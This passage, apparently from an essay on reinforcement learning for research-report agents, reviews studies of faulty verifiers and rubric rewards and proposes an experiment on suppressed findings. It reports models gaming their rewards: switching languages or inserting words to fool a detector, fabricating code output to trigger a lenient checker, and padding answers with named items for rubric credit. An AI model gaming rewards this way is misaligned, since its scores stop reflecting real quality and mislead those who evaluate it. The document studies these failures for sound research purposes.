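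In a more extreme experiment, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repeated English words, which confused the program that detected the language. Both models then got better at arithmetic, after a longer delay.

Abandoning English did no harm here because a sum has the same answer in Chinese. But reporting correct findings that the references lack is valuable, and a model could learn to stop doing it. If references consistently lack findings from the past year, a policy could recover its score by no longer reporting such findings. Its benchmark results would look like the recovery in these experiments, particularly if the benchmark's references were equally old.

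Applying this result to reports is an inference, because Egashira and colleagues tested only arithmetic, with a reward of 0 or 1, and left rubric-based rewards to future work. The pressure against including a new finding in a report should be weaker, because one unwelcome addition doesn't cancel the credit for everything else. But the arithmetic models could express the same correct answer in another form, while a model with a finding that the reference lacks has no accepted form to switch to. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejected every answer in some subject, training on that subject could at best plateau, because nothing the model did would earn a reward.

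Recovery isn't guaranteed even with fixed answers. Gupta and Joshi include an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which the checker's errors depended partly on format. Without a correction for these errors, a small Llama model's score on ARC-C, a test of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

### Wrong rejections by a real checker

The errors in those experiments were artificial, but Xu, Li and colleagues (*TinyV*, 2025) found many similar errors in ordinary use. They had a model answer a large set of mathematics problems and collected about 226,000 answers that a widely used checking program had marked wrong. Two language models then compared each answer with the reference answer, and both judged 38.5% of the answers correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models on only one.

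This is a share of the rejected answers, though the paper's summary gives it as a share of all answers. The usual causes were differences in language, formatting and notation, such as writing a range as an interval instead of an inequality.

Xu and colleagues also measured these errors during training. On average, the program wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts. The errors did the most harm early in training. The program marked every rollout wrong for half of the questions, while the language models did so for only 35%. If a policy solves a hard problem once in eight attempts and the program rejects that attempt, all eight rewards are zero and GRPO gets no training signal from the correct attempt.

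Their remedy is TinyV, a small language model that rechecks rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting the wrongful rejections raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. So natural false negatives can lower the end result as well as delay it.

For research reports, a second look of this kind would help with restatements that the matcher missed because of their wording, but not with real additions. TinyV works because a rejected answer can mean the same thing as the reference answer, whereas an addition has no equivalent in the reference.

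Xu and colleagues also found that models trained only on questions with easily checked answers did poorly on questions whose answers are hard to check. Developers often leave hard-to-check questions out of training because the checking program can't handle them. A developer who trains only on well-established findings, because they are easy to match, may similarly get a model that does poorly at reporting new ones.

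### Rewarding recovery or rewarding quality

A more direct experiment would train one policy to recover a reference and another to produce good work, then compare what they report outside the reference. In *RecoAtlas*, Aouali, Vasile and colleagues (2026) did the first half of this experiment for shopping recommendations.

In their tests, a user might write "I want to become a guitarist", and the agent should suggest products such as a guitar, a tuner, picks and a strap. The reference is three to seven products that one real customer bought or rated highly within a week. The agent has to suggest exactly as many products as the reference contains. Recall and closed precision are therefore equal, and every suitable product outside the reference takes the place of one that could have matched.

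The researchers trained some policies on the share of reference products they recovered. They trained others on a learned reward, a model that scores how well a whole set of products fits the request. This is the share of reference products that each policy recovered on new requests:

| | H&M clothing | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.11% | 6.07% |
| Trained on recovery | 1.30% | 10.40% |
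| Trained on the learned reward | 1.95% | 9.00% |

On clothing, the learned reward did better than training on recovery, even at recovering the reference. Exact matches there are so rare that a reward based on them is nearly always zero, which Aouali and colleagues suggest is why a graded reward helped. On musical instruments, where matches are more common, training on recovery did better.

We can't tell from either result which policy gave better suggestions outside the reference. Aouali and colleagues acknowledge that suitable alternatives may exist there, but they compare the two rewards by scoring both policies on recovery. The learned reward was trained to rank real customers' sets above altered or mismatched ones, so it isn't an independent measure of quality either, and it may also undervalue a good product that those customers didn't buy.

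The researchers also compared two versions of the agent's search tools. The version trained on customer behavior recovered many more reference products, but a language model judge's ratings showed no clear difference in how relevant the suggestions were. Tools can evidently recover more reference products without giving more useful suggestions, so the missing half of the comparison is worth doing.

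### When training leads to padding

The experiments so far suggest that a policy might report too little outside its reference. Experiments with rubrics show the opposite problem, padding, which Ryu and colleagues designed FORK to prevent.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. They classified almost 13,000 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of explanation. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so the rubrics measured almost entirely recall.

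After training on the medical questions, the model wrote answers almost three times as long. A panel of three frontier models compared them with the untrained model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

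As training continued, answers that met more of the criteria for including something also tended to contain more claims and more false ones, but the share of false claims hardly changed. The fall in factual correctness therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model became more careless, because the judges' instructions tied the rating to the number of errors. An answer with three times as many claims could get a lower rating even if its sentences were just as reliable, though it would still expose a patient to more mistakes.

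Weak checking made the problem worse. When GPT-4o-mini applied the medical rubrics during training, the whole panel eventually rejected 65% of the criteria the policy had newly gained credit for, up from 39% at the start. With a stronger checker, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Often the answer covered the right topic but did not make the required point, or made only part of it. A policy can therefore earn credit for a vague sentence on the same topic as the expected finding. The stronger checker reduced this but did not eliminate it.

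Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics and the longer answers as a correlation, because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the cause more directly. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then measured the answers' coverage of rubric criteria and their appropriateness according to separate criteria written by physicians. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in other text.

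The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the rubric reward changed:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so only the first change is clearly larger than the noise. Naming things raises the reward because some of them will be in the rubric and the rest don't affect it. The unmatched names stay in the answer as additions, but the policy includes them because they resemble what a rubric might contain, not because the evidence shows that they matter.

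Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% didn't make them more appropriate. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness. The full method also rewrites the groups and gives each one a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. With this method, appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage reached 35.0, and the needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. The method protects against harmful additions but doesn't give credit for useful ones, and the model's answers were still less appropriate than before training.

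The damage also depended on the subject. In medicine, two judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model. In writing, both preferred the trained one in nearly every comparison, and in science they disagreed. Extra material probably does more harm when a reader needs one clear decision than when the task calls for a rich answer. Writing a research report could be either kind of task.

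### Which failure to expect

A trained model will probably pad its reports when the reward mostly counts matches. It will probably report fewer new findings when unmatched claims lower its score. This happens under closed precision, under a checker that rejects most true claims, and under FORK if its rubric is narrow.

Some rewards could both encourage guessing and discourage reporting new findings. If the reward is recall with a strict word limit, each claim takes space from another, so a policy would fill the report with guesses about what the reference contains and drop findings that are unlikely to match. The report might then contain many additions but few discoveries. Without a word limit, the number of true additions could rise because the policy writes more of everything.

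Crediting additions creates a third risk if the checker consistently accepts some recognizable kind of false claim. Egashira and colleagues tested this by having the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. With "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3% for Qwen and 54.3% for OLMo. With "python", it fell to 0.6% and 2.0%, because the models wrote code and invented its output. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome. So the 21% of false claims that DeepFact-Eval accepts may be harmless if they have little in common, but very harmful if the policy can learn what they share.

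Occasional accurate checks may help. In the arithmetic runs, using the correct checker on one step in ten mostly repaired the milder failures, but the collapse with "python" needed it on every second step. For reports, a developer could use recall on most steps and add a bonus for verified additions on every tenth. Recall by itself neither rewards nor penalizes additions, so the bonus could decide whether the policy learns to report them. With closed precision instead of recall, the other nine steps would penalize additions. Fully fact-checking every addition in a training run would cost $371,000 by the earlier estimate, so checking on one step in ten would cost about $37,000. Nobody has shown that this works for reports, and in most of the arithmetic runs the model kept producing the false trigger alongside correct answers.

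### How to measure the effect directly

None of the studies discussed here counts how many verified additions a policy reports before and after training on references. Researchers could measure this by removing known findings from the references and checking whether the policy still reports them.

The test needs a set of research questions, each with perhaps 20 findings that experts have confirmed as true and relevant. Some questions are for training and the rest are for testing. The researchers then make three versions of the training references:

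- One keeps every finding.
- One lacks findings of a recognizable kind, such as those from the past year or those that appear in only one paper.
- One lacks the same number of findings, chosen at random.

They train a separate policy on each version under the same reward, then count how often each policy reports findings of the recognizable kind on the test questions. The comparison between the first two policies matters most. Comparing a policy before and after training could mislead, because training may also make it better at searching, which would hide a decline in the share of its findings that it reports.

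The third policy shows whether the pattern of the gaps matters. If findings are missing at random, a policy cannot recognize which ones to leave out on a new question. It might still learn to leave out specific findings on the training questions, especially if training repeats each question many times, as in the DR Tulu run. The researchers should therefore report results for training and test questions separately.

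Repeating the experiment under different rewards would test the incentives worked out above. The policy trained without recent findings should report fewer of them under closed precision. Under plain recall, the difference should be small unless space or searches are limited. A bonus for verified additions should mostly remove the difference, as long as the checker accepts recent findings about as often as others. If closed precision caused no drop in reported recent findings, this would be good evidence against extending the arithmetic results to reports.

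The researchers should also count false and irrelevant additions, since a policy that pads its reports might mention many of the missing findings by luck. If the search logs show that a policy still opens the page that contains a finding but leaves the finding out of its report, training has changed what it reports. If it no longer opens the page, training has changed where it looks, and a reminder to include new findings probably wouldn't help.

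The test wouldn't have to be very large. With 200 test questions and five relevant findings for each, every policy would have 1,000 chances to report a relevant finding. For a drop in the reporting rate from 40% to 30%, the standard error of the difference would be about two points if the findings were independent, and somewhat larger in practice because findings on the same question tend to appear or disappear together. Training runs also vary by chance, so the researchers would need several for each version, which would probably be the main expense.

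The drawback of removing findings that experts already know is that they are likely to be easier to locate than ones no expert has noticed. A policy might therefore keep reporting them but stop reporting more unusual ones. The researchers could partly correct for this by including findings published after the experts finished their lists, once someone has confirmed them.
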